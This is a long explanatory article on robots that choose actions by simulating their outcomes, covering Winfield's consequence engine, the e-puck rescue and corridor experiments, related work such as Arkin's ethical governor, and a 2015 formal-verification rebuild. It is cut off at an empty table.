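# Consequentialist decision models on robots: choosing actions by simulating their outcomes

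## Background: what a robot needs in order to choose by consequences, and what existed before 2014

A consequentialist decision model lets a robot choose between actions by comparing their simulated outcomes. Before the robot moves, it or a linked computer simulates each action on a short list, scores the predicted results for the robot and the people nearby, and passes the scores to the software that picks the next move. Most experiments on physical robots have taken place in laboratory arenas, where a marked spot on the floor stands in for a real danger and a second robot for a person. Much of this work comes from Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, who in 2014 gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine" to simulate its possible next actions and score their outcomes.

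Consequentialist decision models for robots belong to machine ethics, which Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes as the question of how to implement ethical behaviour in robots, unmanned vehicles and software. Gips (1991) raised an early version of this question in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, asking what the top-level instructions of a free-ranging mobile robot should look like. Anderson and Anderson (2007) argued in *Machine Ethics* for making the subject a research field. Their first reason was that machines' behaviour already had ethical consequences and would have more.

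### Consequences and duties

Consequentialism is the view that we should judge actions by their outcomes. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which holds that an action is right if and only if it produces at least as much total well-being as any alternative. Duty-based (or deontological) ethics instead requires or forbids actions because of their kind, so breaking a promise can be wrong even when it would do a little more good. A duty-based machine therefore has to recognise what kind of action it is about to perform, while a consequentialist machine has to predict what will happen.

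Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, give two reasons for starting with consequentialism: many cultures share a conception of morality in which it is implicit, and a robot that can simulate its actions can test their outcomes before acting. The second reason is more convincing, because judging actions by their outcomes requires predicting those outcomes, which simulation does. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), the preprint of the same work, presents consequentialism only as a reasonable starting point among other conceivable systems, and neither reason shows that it is the correct theory.

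Critics had already raised two objections to putting utilitarianism on a machine. One is that the theory asks for the action that will in fact turn out best, which nobody can know in advance. The other is that no computer could work out all the consequences of all actions for everyone for all time. Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, replied that both objections mistake a criterion for a procedure. Utilitarianism states what makes an action right, and an agent may use some other method to decide. Cloos's method was standard decision theory: choose the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

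$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ is its value. This deals with the worry about omniscience. It does less for the worry about computation, because the robot must still stop predicting somewhere, and whatever lies beyond that horizon of time, distance or persons counts for nothing in the sum.

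### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

Roboticists usually describe how far a machine has got with a scheme from the philosopher James Moor. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes four kinds of agent:

- An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter ethically. Moor's example is a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as fixed responses for safety or security. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is one.
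- An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent has in addition the features we attribute to ourselves as moral agents, such as consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Moor thought the explicit agent was the right target for robot ethics, but in 2007 he still called it futuristic. Winfield later wrote in *How ethical is your ethical robot* that robots had barely reached this category and that a huge gulf separates it from full agency. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, also count the Bristol robots as explicit agents.

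Whether the robots count as explicit agents depends on how strictly the term is defined. Moor allows that an explicit agent may merely act as if it had general principles, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents can be a matter of degree. A robot with a single built-in rule about people and holes is a borderline case. It differs from the cash machine because its rule concerns outcomes, so its software has to work out which movement satisfies the rule in each new layout of people and dangers. Moor also proposed testing such machines by comparing their decisions with human judgments of the same cases or, preferably, by asking for their justifications and assessing those. A robot that moves correctly but leaves no record of why it did so passes only the first part of this test.

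### Four stages: generate, predict, evaluate, select

All the decision models in this field have the same four stages: the robot generates candidate actions (the options it will simulate, usually places to move to), predicts the outcome of each, evaluates the predictions, and selects an action. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, gives the example of a robot with a wall to its left and a deep hole straight ahead. It can move ahead left, ahead, or ahead right, or it can stand still. In the simulation, the robot hits the wall after 5 cm if it moves ahead left, and reaches the hole after 10 cm if it moves ahead. If it moves ahead right, it travels 20 cm safely, and if it stands still, it travels 0 cm. The evaluator rejects the first two actions and returns the other two as safe. The robot's ordinary controller then chooses to move ahead right because that brings the robot closer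 to its destination.

When a person is also walking towards the hole, Winfield replaces the verdict "collision or no collision" with a danger rating for each party, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. If the robot goes left or stands still, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both end up in the hole and score 10. If it goes right, it bumps into the person at low speed, which scores 4 for both and keeps her from falling. A robot that considered only its own safety would never choose to go right. The candidate actions and the simulator are the same as before, so the ethics comes entirely from the evaluation.

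In the simplest case, the designer fixes the candidate actions in advance, though software could also generate them as the robot runs, as Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) point out in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*. Every extra candidate adds computing time. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a few are enough, citing a study of human reasoning in which people weighed no more than two or three strategies in the best-fitting model. This seems optimistic, because a robot cannot choose a rescue that isn't among its candidates, and it lacks the experience that probably makes people's two or three options good ones.

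To predict the consequences of its actions, a robot needs an internal model, which is a simulation of the robot, its surroundings and the other agents in them. This simulation can be run by the robot or for it. Winfield lists what an ordinary robot simulator must do to serve as an internal model. It must start from the real positions of everything around the robot, which requires a tracking system. It must run one action for a fixed time, then return to the same starting state and run the next. It must also output the final state of each run in a form the evaluator can use. A copy of the real robot's controller drives the simulated robot, so that the two react alike.

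Vanderelst and Winfield call the human model potentially the most challenging component, and suggest that it need only be as elaborate as the robot's job requires. They give the examples of a shop robot that predicts when to approach a customer and a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting her from bed. These are narrow predictions about people behaving as expected, whereas a robot that prevents accidents has to predict unexpected behavior.

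Simulation speed is another constraint. Winfield reports that simulating one complex humanoid, the ECCE-Robot, took about four seconds on a workstation for each second of movement. A coarser simulation runs faster but predicts less accurately. Roboticists use the term "reality gap" for the difference between what a simulation predicts and what physical sensors and motors do.

Evaluation turns the predicted outcomes into a form the robot can rank. Vanderelst and Winfield's design gives each action a single number, and they say that the way the software combines the outcomes determines which ethical rules the robot implements. The robot can then take the action with the highest number, or it can rule out only the unacceptable actions and let the controller choose among the rest. Dennis and Fisher observe that most ethical software before 2018 could only veto or rank what another system proposed.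 That may be enough to stop a robot from hitting somebody, but to rescue somebody, the robot must abandon its task for an action that isn't part of it.

### Adding an evaluating layer to the controller

Robot controllers differ widely in detail, but Vanderelst and Winfield note that most can be described in three layers. The top layer sets long-term goals, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle layer turns a goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom layer turns tasks into motor actions, such as raising an arm or turning a wrist.

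They add a fourth layer to this, which they call the ethical layer, to check proposed behaviour before the robot carries it out. They built a version of it for humanoid robots in 2016–2017. The ethical layer can examine proposals from any of the other three layers, but to evaluate a goal it has to break it down into the motor actions it would lead to, because a physical simulation can only predict the effects of movement.

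A designer doesn't have to keep the evaluation separate from the rest of the controller. Vanderelst and Winfield concede that people most likely make ethical decisions with the same machinery as all other decisions, and that a robot's ethical functions could be spread through its existing layers. Like the roboticist Ronald Arkin, they argue for separation on engineering grounds. A separate layer can act as a fail-safe just before the robot moves, and engineers can inspect it, or prove things about it, without analysing the whole controller. They can also add the layer to a robot whose controller somebody else designed. However, such a proof covers only the layer's reasoning. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop short of a hole, the person can still fall in even though the layer applied its rules perfectly.

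### Asimov's laws as a test code

An evaluating layer needs rules to evaluate by, and the experimenters took theirs from the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov introduced in science fiction short stories in the 1940s. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm by failing to act. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two.

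Hardly anyone in the field defends these laws as an ethics for real robots. Moor points out that a robot that took the First Law literally might abandon its owner to prevent harm elsewhere, or interfere with any human plan that carried some risk. Vanderelst and Winfield report that the Andersons rejected the laws because they can conflict with one another. Cloos cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who objected that robots lack the perceptual subtlety to apply abstract concepts like "injury" and "harm" to real situations.

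Vanderelst and Winfield still used Asimov's laws to demonstrate a mechanism, but say that they assign them no particular status. They chose the laws because they explicitly address how robots should behave towards humans, unlike general theories such as utilitarianism. The laws also suit an experiment because they are already ranked by priority and readers know them well enough to see at once whether the robot has complied. The laboratory setting also avoids Brooks's objection, because "harm" there just means reaching a place that the experimenter has designated as dangerous. In his chapter, Winfield notes that the scheme of danger ratings matches the First and Third Laws well, but adds that this does not make a robot ethical in any sense that an ethicist would have to accept.

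Nallur classes Asimov's laws as consequentialist, although they read like a list of duties. The First Law's clause about inaction supports this classification, because a robot must predict what will happen if it stands still to know whether standing still violates the law.

### Ethics for robots before 2014

Cloos's Utilibot, which was never built, was the most thoroughly consequentialist of the early proposals. The household robot would mop floors, make tea and watch over one person's health. Two probabilistic networks would estimate the person's medical state and the hazards of the home, such as the probability of a fall when the floor is wet. A third network would add the robot's possible actions and the value of the states they led to. A planner would then treat the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes, and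 compute the best action for every state the robot might be in.

The Utilibot's values ran from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs, with a fever of 104°F at perhaps −800. Cloos argued that this scale avoids arbitrariness because biology determines the normal values for vital signs. It does, but scoring a high fever at −800 rather than −300 is still a choice, and the robot's trade-offs would depend on such choices.

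The medical model is a further weak point. Cloos lists a chewable aspirin among the "non-threatening" measures the robot would take in an emergency, and recommends it for strokes. Some strokes are bleeds, which aspirin can make worse, so even a robot with ideal values could have harmed the person it was treating if it used this model. Cloos also postpones the problem of weighing one person's good against another's. The first version would monitor a single user, the second would add psychological well-being, and only the third would consider another person, using game theory.

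Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built working software for autonomous weapons, called an "ethical governor" after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Dennis and Fisher say that the field generally credits the group with the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. The governor intercepts any lethal action that the rest of the system proposes, turns information about the situation into logical statements, and checks these against prohibitions from the laws of war and obligations from the rules of engagement. It blocks the action if a prohibition forbids it or no obligation requires it. Otherwise, it searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage.

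Two of the group's simulated scenarios show how these parts differ. In one, an armed drone finds enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery. The governor treats the cemetery as protected cultural property and suppresses the attack without weighing costs and benefits. In the other, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor searches through combinations of weapon and release position, estimates the damage from each, and selects one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. This search is already a consequentialist generate-predict-evaluate-select loop, run within limits set by duties.

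The governor was tested only in simulation, with invented figures for the weapons. Dennis and Fisher note that the scenarios supplied information about targets in advance, which a real drone would have to gather itself. Nallur doubts that any known governor could judge whether an attack is proportionate. Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department would adopt the architecture.

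Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson based their work mainly on duties. Their first system was a medical adviser that derived general rules from example cases in biomedical ethics. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save his life, for instance, the program would advise the nurse to try again to change his mind, but the nurse could ignore the advice. According to Nallur, nobody tested this system in real use. In 2010 the Andersons programmed a NAO, a commercially sold humanoid robot, with an ethical principle. Vanderelst and Winfield, writing in 2017, knew of only two efforts that had equipped real robots with even limited moral principles, the Andersons' NAO project and their own group's work from 2014.

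The Andersons' later system, GenEth, is a fuller example of their approach. Each action receives a score on every relevant ethical feature, such as harm to the patient or respect for the patient's autonomy. To compare two actions, the program calculates the differences between their scores, then uses a principle learned from the judgments of professional ethicists to determine which action is preferable for that pattern of differences. It might choose an action that is much worse for privacy if the alternative is slightly worse for safety. In 2016, the Andersons and a colleague connected GenEth to a simulated NAO robot, with six possible actions and eight features to consider.

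These projects mostly lacked a way for the robot to find out for itself what its actions would lead to. Dennis and Fisher similarly complain that the case studies in their survey either establish the facts by very simple means or get them from an outside source, and then concentrate on the reasoning that follows.

### Robots that simulate themselves

Other roboticists had been working on prediction, without much thought of ethics. Blum and colleagues trace the idea to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a small-scale model of the world in its head could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett put the idea in an evolutionary setting by distinguishing "Darwinian" creatures, which adapt only through natural selection, from "Skinnerian" creatures, which learn by trying actions out, and "Popperian" creatures,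 which test actions on an internal model and discard the bad ones before acting. Winfield describes a robot with an internal simulation as an artificial Popperian creature.

Control engineers had long used more limited internal models, typically sets of equations for the machine under control, which represent the environment only as a source of disturbances. An embedded simulator also models the robot's surroundings, so it can predict that the robot will collide with a wall. Winfield's chapter reviews the robots that came closest to having one before 2014.

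Bongard and colleagues (2006) built a four-legged, starfish-like robot that used simulation to learn the shape of its own body. After damage, the robot could learn its new shape and recover the ability to move, but it modelled only its body. Vaughan and Zuluaga (2006) had a robot simulate both itself and its environment to plan a route with incomplete knowledge of its own workings. Winfield considers this perhaps the first experimental proof that a robot can use a model of itself to anticipate unsafe actions and avoid them. Marques and Holland (2009) introduced the term "functional imagination" for the mechanism by which a robot covertly simulates actions and their consequences to guide what it does next. Vanderelst and Winfield adopted the term and linked it to a cognitive science theory that human thinking is a kind of covert action, in which the brain simulates movements and the sensations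 they would produce.

According to Winfield, these simulations were meant to help the robot with its own movements and tasks, such as walking again, reaching a destination or picking up an object, and were not used to predict harm to others. Predicting such harm takes little extra machinery, however. A simulator that already tracks moving objects and models the hazards around them can predict whether a person will fall into a hole in the same way it predicts whether the robot will, if it has some model of where the person is going.

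## 2014: Wheeled robots that simulate their next actions

*Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) extended robot self-simulation to protecting others. The robot's consequence engine simulates about 30 possible moves twice a second, along with the movements of nearby robots. If the simulation predicts that another robot will drive into a hole, the first robot leaves its own route to intercept it.

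### How the consequence engine works

The consequence engine runs in parallel with the robot's ordinary controller. Without it, the robot can still drive around and avoid obstacles, but it cannot look ahead. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The engine sets up its simulation from the tracked positions and runs every candidate action in turn, while the other simulated agents continue with their own movements.
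2. An "action evaluator" turns the physical result of each run, such as a collision or a fall, into danger values for the robot and for the other agents.
3. A separate component, the "safety/ethical logic", applies the designers' rules to the danger values and gives each action a weight.
4. The engine passes the weighted actions to the robot's controller, which selects one.

The rules are in a separate component, so a designer can change what the robot protects without changing the simulator. In a blog post about the engine, Winfield (2014) describes three meanings of a "bad" outcome. For a safer robot, it means an unsafe outcome. For an ethical robot, it might mean a breach of something like Asimov's laws, and for a robot that must comply with a technical standard, it might just mean "not allowed".

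The same post describes the engine as a governor that inhibits bad actions and never prescribes good ones, which would not be enough for a rescue. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes the engine as also able to recommend new actions to prevent an accident.

### A person walking towards a hole

The 2014 paper illustrates the logic with the scene from Winfield's chapter and the same danger values, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

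| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

Winfield and colleagues propose a rule with two branches. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the logic outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it outputs whichever actions are least dangerous for the person. In the table, the person's values are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They aren't all equal, so the second branch applies, and the robot chooses "ahead right", which has the lowest value, and bumps into the person. If she were far away and walking in the other direction, her values would all be 0, and the first branch would apply.

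This rule gives the person's safety strict priority over the robot's, as Asimov's laws do. The second branch ignores the robot's own danger values, so the robot would choose an action certain to drop it into the hole if that reduced the person's danger from 1 to 0.

The rule can also allow the robot to drive into the hole needlessly. Suppose the person is standing still to the robot's right, in no danger from the hole. Turning right would hit her, which scores 4, and the other three actions score 0 for her. Because her scores differ, the second branch applies and outputs all three actions that are safe for her, including driving straight into the hole. The rule doesn't rank the two actions that would also keep the robot safe above that one. A designer could fix this by checking the robot's own safety among the actions the second branch outputs. Winfield and colleagues present the rule only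 as a form that the logic might take, and their physical robots scored actions differently.

### From four actions to thirty

For the physical trials, the researchers used e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots for teaching engineering. The arena measured 220 by 180 cm, and the hole was a 60 by 60 cm square that existed only in software. The ethical robot had the consequence engine. The proxy human was another e-puck with a much simpler controller, which drove it straight ahead and steered it away from anything its infrared sensors detected at close range. The proxy human had no information about the hole.

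Much of the ethical robot's computing and sensing took place outside its body. Its internal model ran in Stage, an open-source two-dimensional robot simulator that needed more computing power than the e-puck had, so the researchers ran it on a laptop connected to the robot by WiFi. They ran the consequence engine and action selection on the laptop too, which reduced network delays and made logging easier. A motion-capture system with cameras above the arena supplied the other robots' positions, and the ethical robot used its own sensors only for short-range obstacle avoidance. The researchers had programmed the hole into the simulation beforehand, so the robot could not have responded if somebody had moved it. The trials therefore tested prediction and evaluation with nearly perfect perception.

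The four actions in the worked example suit one scene. For more flexible behaviour, Winfield and colleagues laid a 6 by 5 grid of points over a 1 m by 1 m area around the hole and the robot's goal. Each candidate action was to drive to one of these 30 points, some of which were inside the hole.

With so many actions, the designers needed a formula for the values, and they used potential functions. A potential function gives every point in space a number, much as a contour map gives every place a height, and the robot moves towards the better numbers. One function drew the robot towards its goal. A stronger one drew it towards any robot in danger, and was zero when nobody was. The basic value of a grid point $p$ was their sum:

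$$V(p)=V_{\text{goal}}(p)+V_{\text{rescue}}(p).$$

The safety/ethical logic then accounted for the danger the simulation predicted for each robot, for example by penalising points that would take the ethical robot into the hole.

This decision model differs from the one in the table. The if-then rule puts the person first however much the robot stands to lose, but a sum does so only if the rescue function outweighs everything else.

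The designers knew that approaching a robot in danger would help it, so they built a pull towards that robot into the rescue function. Winfield and colleagues say that this function wasn't strictly necessary but significantly improved the rescuing robot's reaction times. They report no trials without it, so it is hard to tell how much of the rescue came from comparing simulated outcomes and how much from the pull. The rescuing robot did need a prediction to detect the danger. But the robot acting as a proxy human was driving straight at a fixed square, so extending a line along its current heading would have given much the same warning as a full simulation.

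### The simulation budget

The number of actions that the engine can consider depends on how fast it simulates. Stage ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine started a new cycle every 0.5 s, so it could simulate 300 s of movement per cycle. The researchers chose to look 10 s ahead, which gives

$$N=\frac{600\times 0.5\ \text{s}}{10\ \text{s}}=30$$

candidate actions, exactly as many as there were points in the grid. In 10 s the ethical robot could travel at most 1 m, and the proxy human travelled 0.7 m. The calculation leaves out the time for evaluating the results, which Winfield and colleagues treat as negligible.

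Simulating twice as far ahead would halve the number of actions the robot could test in the same time. A grid with the same spacing over the whole arena would have had about 100 points and needed more than three times the available computing time, so the researchers restricted it to the area around the hole and the goal. The simulations are fast enough because the robots are simple. At the speed Winfield reports for the humanoid ECCE-Robot, half a second of computing would simulate an eighth of a second of one action. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, still give the engine's typical workload as 30 actions, each simulated 10 s ahead, every half second.

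### Rescuing one proxy human

The first trial had no proxy human. The researchers placed the ethical robot so that the goal function alone would have driven it straight into the hole. The engine penalised the points that led there, and the robot went around the hole in every run.

They then added a proxy human heading straight for the hole. In a typical run, the ethical robot set off on the same path as before. By 4 s, the simulation had predicted that the proxy human would fall, and the ethical robot was turning to intercept the proxy human. The two met at 5.6 s. The proxy human's infrared sensors detected the ethical robot as an obstacle, and its avoidance routine turned it away from the hole. The ethical robot then returned to its original route and reached its goal at 14.8 s. Winfield and colleagues report that the rescue succeeded every time, but they don't give the number of runs.

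The rescue worked because the proxy human's controller reliably turned it away from anything close by. A distracted person might trip over the robot, or step around it and carry on towards the hole.

The ethical robot simply predicted that the proxy human would keep its current heading and speed. Real e-pucks don't drive in perfectly straight lines, and Stage doesn't reproduce their movements exactly. Winfield and colleagues explain that the engine compensated for this reality gap by replacing its predictions every half second with new ones based on the latest tracked positions. As the robots got closer to each other, the predictions had less time to become inaccurate.

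### Two proxy humans and one rescuer

Winfield (2014) writes in *On internal models, part 2* that the group then felt the paper needed to do more than report that the robot worked. They added a second proxy human, as far from the hole as the first and also pointing towards it. The if-then rule does not cover this case because it compares outcomes for only one person.

In 33 runs, the ethical robot rescued one proxy human 16 times, both 3 times (9%) and neither 14 times, so it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs. Winfield later described these trials, together with a repeat on humanoids, as probably the first experiments to confront a robot with an ethical dilemma.

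The robot had enough time to rescue one proxy human even in the runs where both fell. Winfield found from the videos that it failed because it would start towards one, turn towards the other almost immediately, and lose too much time to reach either. He calls this dithering. In one of these runs, the simulation had predicted danger for both by 5.7 s, but at 7.6 s the robot was still heading for neither, and by 10.5 s it was too late to rescue either.

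Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, blame the robot's lack of memory. Every half second, the engine evaluates all its options again, with no record of which rescue is already under way. When two rescues have almost equal scores, a small movement can reverse their ranking. The lack of memory had also made the robot reliable when only one rescue was needed, because it kept old prediction errors from persisting.

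The researchers were more surprised by the successes, which they attribute to noise. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the simulation sometimes predicted danger for one proxy human before the other. The engine's coarse timing also helped, because a proxy human moved about 3.5 cm between updates. With even a tiny lead, one proxy human could be the only one in predicted danger for a whole cycle, and the ethical robot would set off towards it. Once that proxy human was safe, the ethical robot faced the same situation as in the previous trial, and three times it reached the other proxy human before that one got to the hole.

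The 58% therefore depends on the set-up as much as on the decision model. The figure would probably have been lower if the researchers had placed the robots more precisely. It is also imprecise, since 33 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 73%.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two proxy humans, but chose not to. They argue that such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering, and that roboticists and ethicists would have to design and validate ethical robots together. Winfield says they also wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma.

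This is a good reason not to let engineers decide that a robot should rescue children before adults, but it's a less convincing reason not to toss a coin. A commenter on Winfield's post pointed out that in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot that faces two exactly equal harms picks one at random without hesitating further. Choosing at random doesn't require deciding whose life matters more, and it would probably have saved a proxy human in most of the 14 runs in which both fell. Leaving the rule out wasn't neutral, because the robot sometimes rescued neither when it could have rescued one.

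The 2015 slides include the option of making the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, but describe this as "just as bad", which seems too harsh. A robot that never reconsiders would do badly if the first person stopped short of the hole while the second kept walking. But in the situation the researchers tested, it would probably have done better than a robot that kept turning back. Control engineers often use a compromise called hysteresis, in which a system switches only when the alternative is better by a clear margin. Winfield and colleagues report no test of either approach, and in 2018 Winfield was still calling the robot "pathologically indecisive".

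### The corridor experiments

A robot can also use the same engine to look after only itself. Blum and colleagues tested this with six e-pucks in a corridor 2.2 m long and 1 m wide. One robot had the consequence engine and had to travel 2 m to the far end. The other five started at random positions with random headings, drove straight ahead, and turned away from walls and from each other. The researchers compare these five to people looking at their smartphones while walking.

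A candidate action counted as safe if no other robot came within 22 cm at any time in the simulation. The 18 grid points had base values that rose towards the far end of the corridor. If the engine predicted that an action would be unsafe, it subtracted a penalty, typically 100 times the largest base value, so its only role in this experiment was effectively to rule out unsafe actions.

The simulation included the walls, the robot's own encounters with other robots, and those robots' reactions to one another. The engine could therefore predict that two other robots would meet and that one of them would then turn into the robot's path.

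To save computing time, the engine ignored any grid point or robot outside an "attention area" around the robot, which left about nine simulations per cycle. It also varied how far ahead it simulated, between 7.5 and 15 s. If a prediction was safe, it lengthened the simulation by 50% for the next cycle, and if not, it shortened the simulation by 20% and reran it. Simulating further ahead isn't always better, because in a crowded corridor nearly every action eventually leads to a close encounter. A robot that simulated far enough ahead would find no safe action and would be paralysed.

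For comparison, Blum and colleagues ran the same robot without the engine. It drove straight for the goal at full speed and used only its infrared sensors to avoid collisions. They ran each version 54 times with physical robots and 88 times purely in simulation, and gave both versions the same starting conditions. The table shows the averages.

| | Physical, no engine | Physical, engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, engine |
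|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time to reach the goal | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

With the engine, the physical robot spent far less time close to others, but it took about 60% longer and drove 37% farther. In his blog summary of the work by Blum and colleagues, Winfield writes that the engine cut the share of dangerous time to zero, which is nearly right for the simulated runs but not for the physical ones.

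The comparison also makes the engine look more useful than it is. The robot without it had infrared sensors that reach only a few centimetres, so it had no chance of keeping others 22 cm away. The robot with the engine received every robot's position from the motion-capture system. It therefore had both better information and the ability to predict, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A useful third version would have had the tracking data but no simulation, and steered away from any robot that came too close. It would probably have done much better than 25%.

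Blum and colleagues call the simulated and physical results remarkably close, which is fair for most of the table. However, without the engine, the simulated robot took more than 25 s to cover a distance that the physical one covered in under 20 s. The researchers also had to discard simulated runs in which a robot got stuck on a wall or on another robot. This happened in 10–20% of simulated runs but did not happen with physical robots.

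In a separate test, Blum and colleagues recorded six robots for 489 s and compared their actual paths with the simulator's predictions. Predictions further into the future had larger errors. They attribute most of the error to the calibration of the motion-capture system rather than to the simulator. The system's coordinates were rotated about 3° relative to the arena, which puts a prediction about 5 cm off after 1 m of travel. A robot that had to locate people with its own camera would face larger measurement errors, and they list this among the unsolved problems in building a self-contained version.

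They also warned that the engine is designed as if no other robot had one. If two robots with engines approach each other, each predicts that the other will keep going straight, and both may swerve the same way. Winfield reports testing this in the "pedestrian experiment". In four of five runs the robots passed each other without trouble. In the fifth, each turned into the other's path, and they did a brief dance, as people do on a pavement, before getting past. Symmetry caused the problem, as in the two-human dilemma, but here the result was a harmless delay of a few seconds.

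### Does the robot count as ethical?

Winfield and colleagues call their robot "minimally ethical", a description that the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey disputes. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Sharkey (2017) credits the study with producing a working example instead of another abstract discussion. But she argues that the robot's preferences are those of its programmers, and that its apparent hesitation between two proxy humans also results from its programming. It can handle only one kind of situation and cannot justify what it does. She suggests calling it an implicit ethical agent, in the same category as Moor's cash machine. More generally, she objects that roboticists use words like "ethical" and "moral" for behaviour that often has more to do with safety.

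Winfield had already conceded several of these points. He calls the robot an "ethical zombie", and the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016) quotes him as saying that it behaves ethically "not because it chooses to but because it's programmed to do so". He also accepts that it can't justify its decisions afterwards.

Winfield defends the word "ethical" partly by citing the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who read the 2014 paper. He reports her argument that any plausible moral theory has to give some weight to an action's consequences, even if it holds that other things matter too. A robot that responds to consequences is therefore responding to one kind of moral consideration. This is a much weaker claim than saying that it can pick the right action all things considered. Winfield also argues that the robot reasons about ethics, because it simulates its options,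 evaluates the results and applies ethical rules to choose between them. He therefore classes it as an explicit agent.

Sharkey's complaint about programming seems the weakest of her objections, because it would exclude every machine, and Winfield doesn't claim that his robot has free will. Her point about safety is harder to answer, because a car's automatic emergency brake also predicts a collision with a pedestrian and acts to prevent it. Reilly-Cooper's argument implies that the brake responds to a moral consideration too, yet most people would call it a safety feature.

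Unlike the brake, the robot in the hole example accepts danger to itself for somebody else's sake. The table shows it taking a 4 when it could have had a 0. But in the trials, the e-pucks' scoring included no penalty for getting too close to another robot, because the researchers left collision avoidance to the infrared sensors. As far as its scores went, the physical robot gave up only some progress towards its goal. The abstract's statement that the robot can compromise its own safety to protect another therefore describes the worked example better than the trials.

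The two sides are closer on whether anyone should use such robots. In the 2015 slides, Winfield and colleagues asked whether there was a moral imperative to try to build ethical robots, and why anyone would build amoral ones given the choice. By 2019 Winfield was more cautious. In his part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), he describes the research as a scientific attempt to find out whether computers can model moral behaviour at all, and what machinery that takes. He says he remains sceptical about the wisdom of putting artificial moral agents into the real world. Sharkey sees some value in continuing the research, but thinks it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence.

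## 2015: The decision model rebuilt for formal verification

The e-puck trials could not establish that the robot always picks the best available option. Each run follows one of a vast number of possible paths, determined partly by noise. Even 100 successes in 100 runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and would give no evidence about layouts that nobody tried. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore rebuilt the consequence engine as a program that a computer could check exhaustively. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher were computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, where a group had spent eight years developing tools for verifying autonomous software.

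### How model checking works

A model checker needs a model with a finite number of states and a property written in formal logic, such as "the robot never enters the hole". It starts from the initial state, follows every possible transition, and looks for a run that violates the property. If it finds one, it can output that run so the engineer can see how the failure happens. Otherwise, the property holds in every run of the model, including unlikely ones.

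If two people each either step forward or stand still, there are four possibilities per time step and 64 sequences after three steps. A trial samples one of these sequences, whereas a model checker covers them all. It can often do this with little computation, because many sequences lead to the same state and it only has to explore each state once.

Engineers usually write the model by hand, so it may not match the software. Dennis and colleagues avoided this by using AJPF, a checker that runs the program itself. AJPF saves the program's state at each choice, tries one branch, then goes back and tries the next. It can also check statements about a program's "beliefs", meaning the stored facts that the program acts on. Dennis, Fisher and Webster point out in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* that the results then apply directly to the software that engineers will deploy. The disadvantage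 is that a check can take minutes, hours or, in extreme cases, days.

The group lost much of that advantage here, because the program they verified was not the one that controlled the robots in 2014. AJPF only checks Java, and the e-pucks' engine was written in Python, so the researchers had to write a new one.

### Filtering actions for one type of actor at a time

The rebuilt engine first simulates every available action and lists its outcomes, each of which pairs a type of actor with an event, such as "human, hole". It then discards actions until only the most ethical ones remain. For this, the designers supply a map $f$ from outcomes to severity numbers, and an order of precedence that puts humans before robots. For each type of actor $h$, the engine adds up the severities of the outcomes $O_h(a)$ that action $a$ has for that type:

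$$S_h(a)=\sum_{o\in O_h(a)} f(o).$$

The decision model keeps the actions with the lowest sum, then repeats this step on the remaining actions for the next type of actor. If several actions remain after the last step, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

Suppose two humans are each one step from the hole and the robot can reach only human 1. The table uses the 2014 danger values of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall.

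| Robot's action | Sum for humans | Sum for robot |
|---|---|---|
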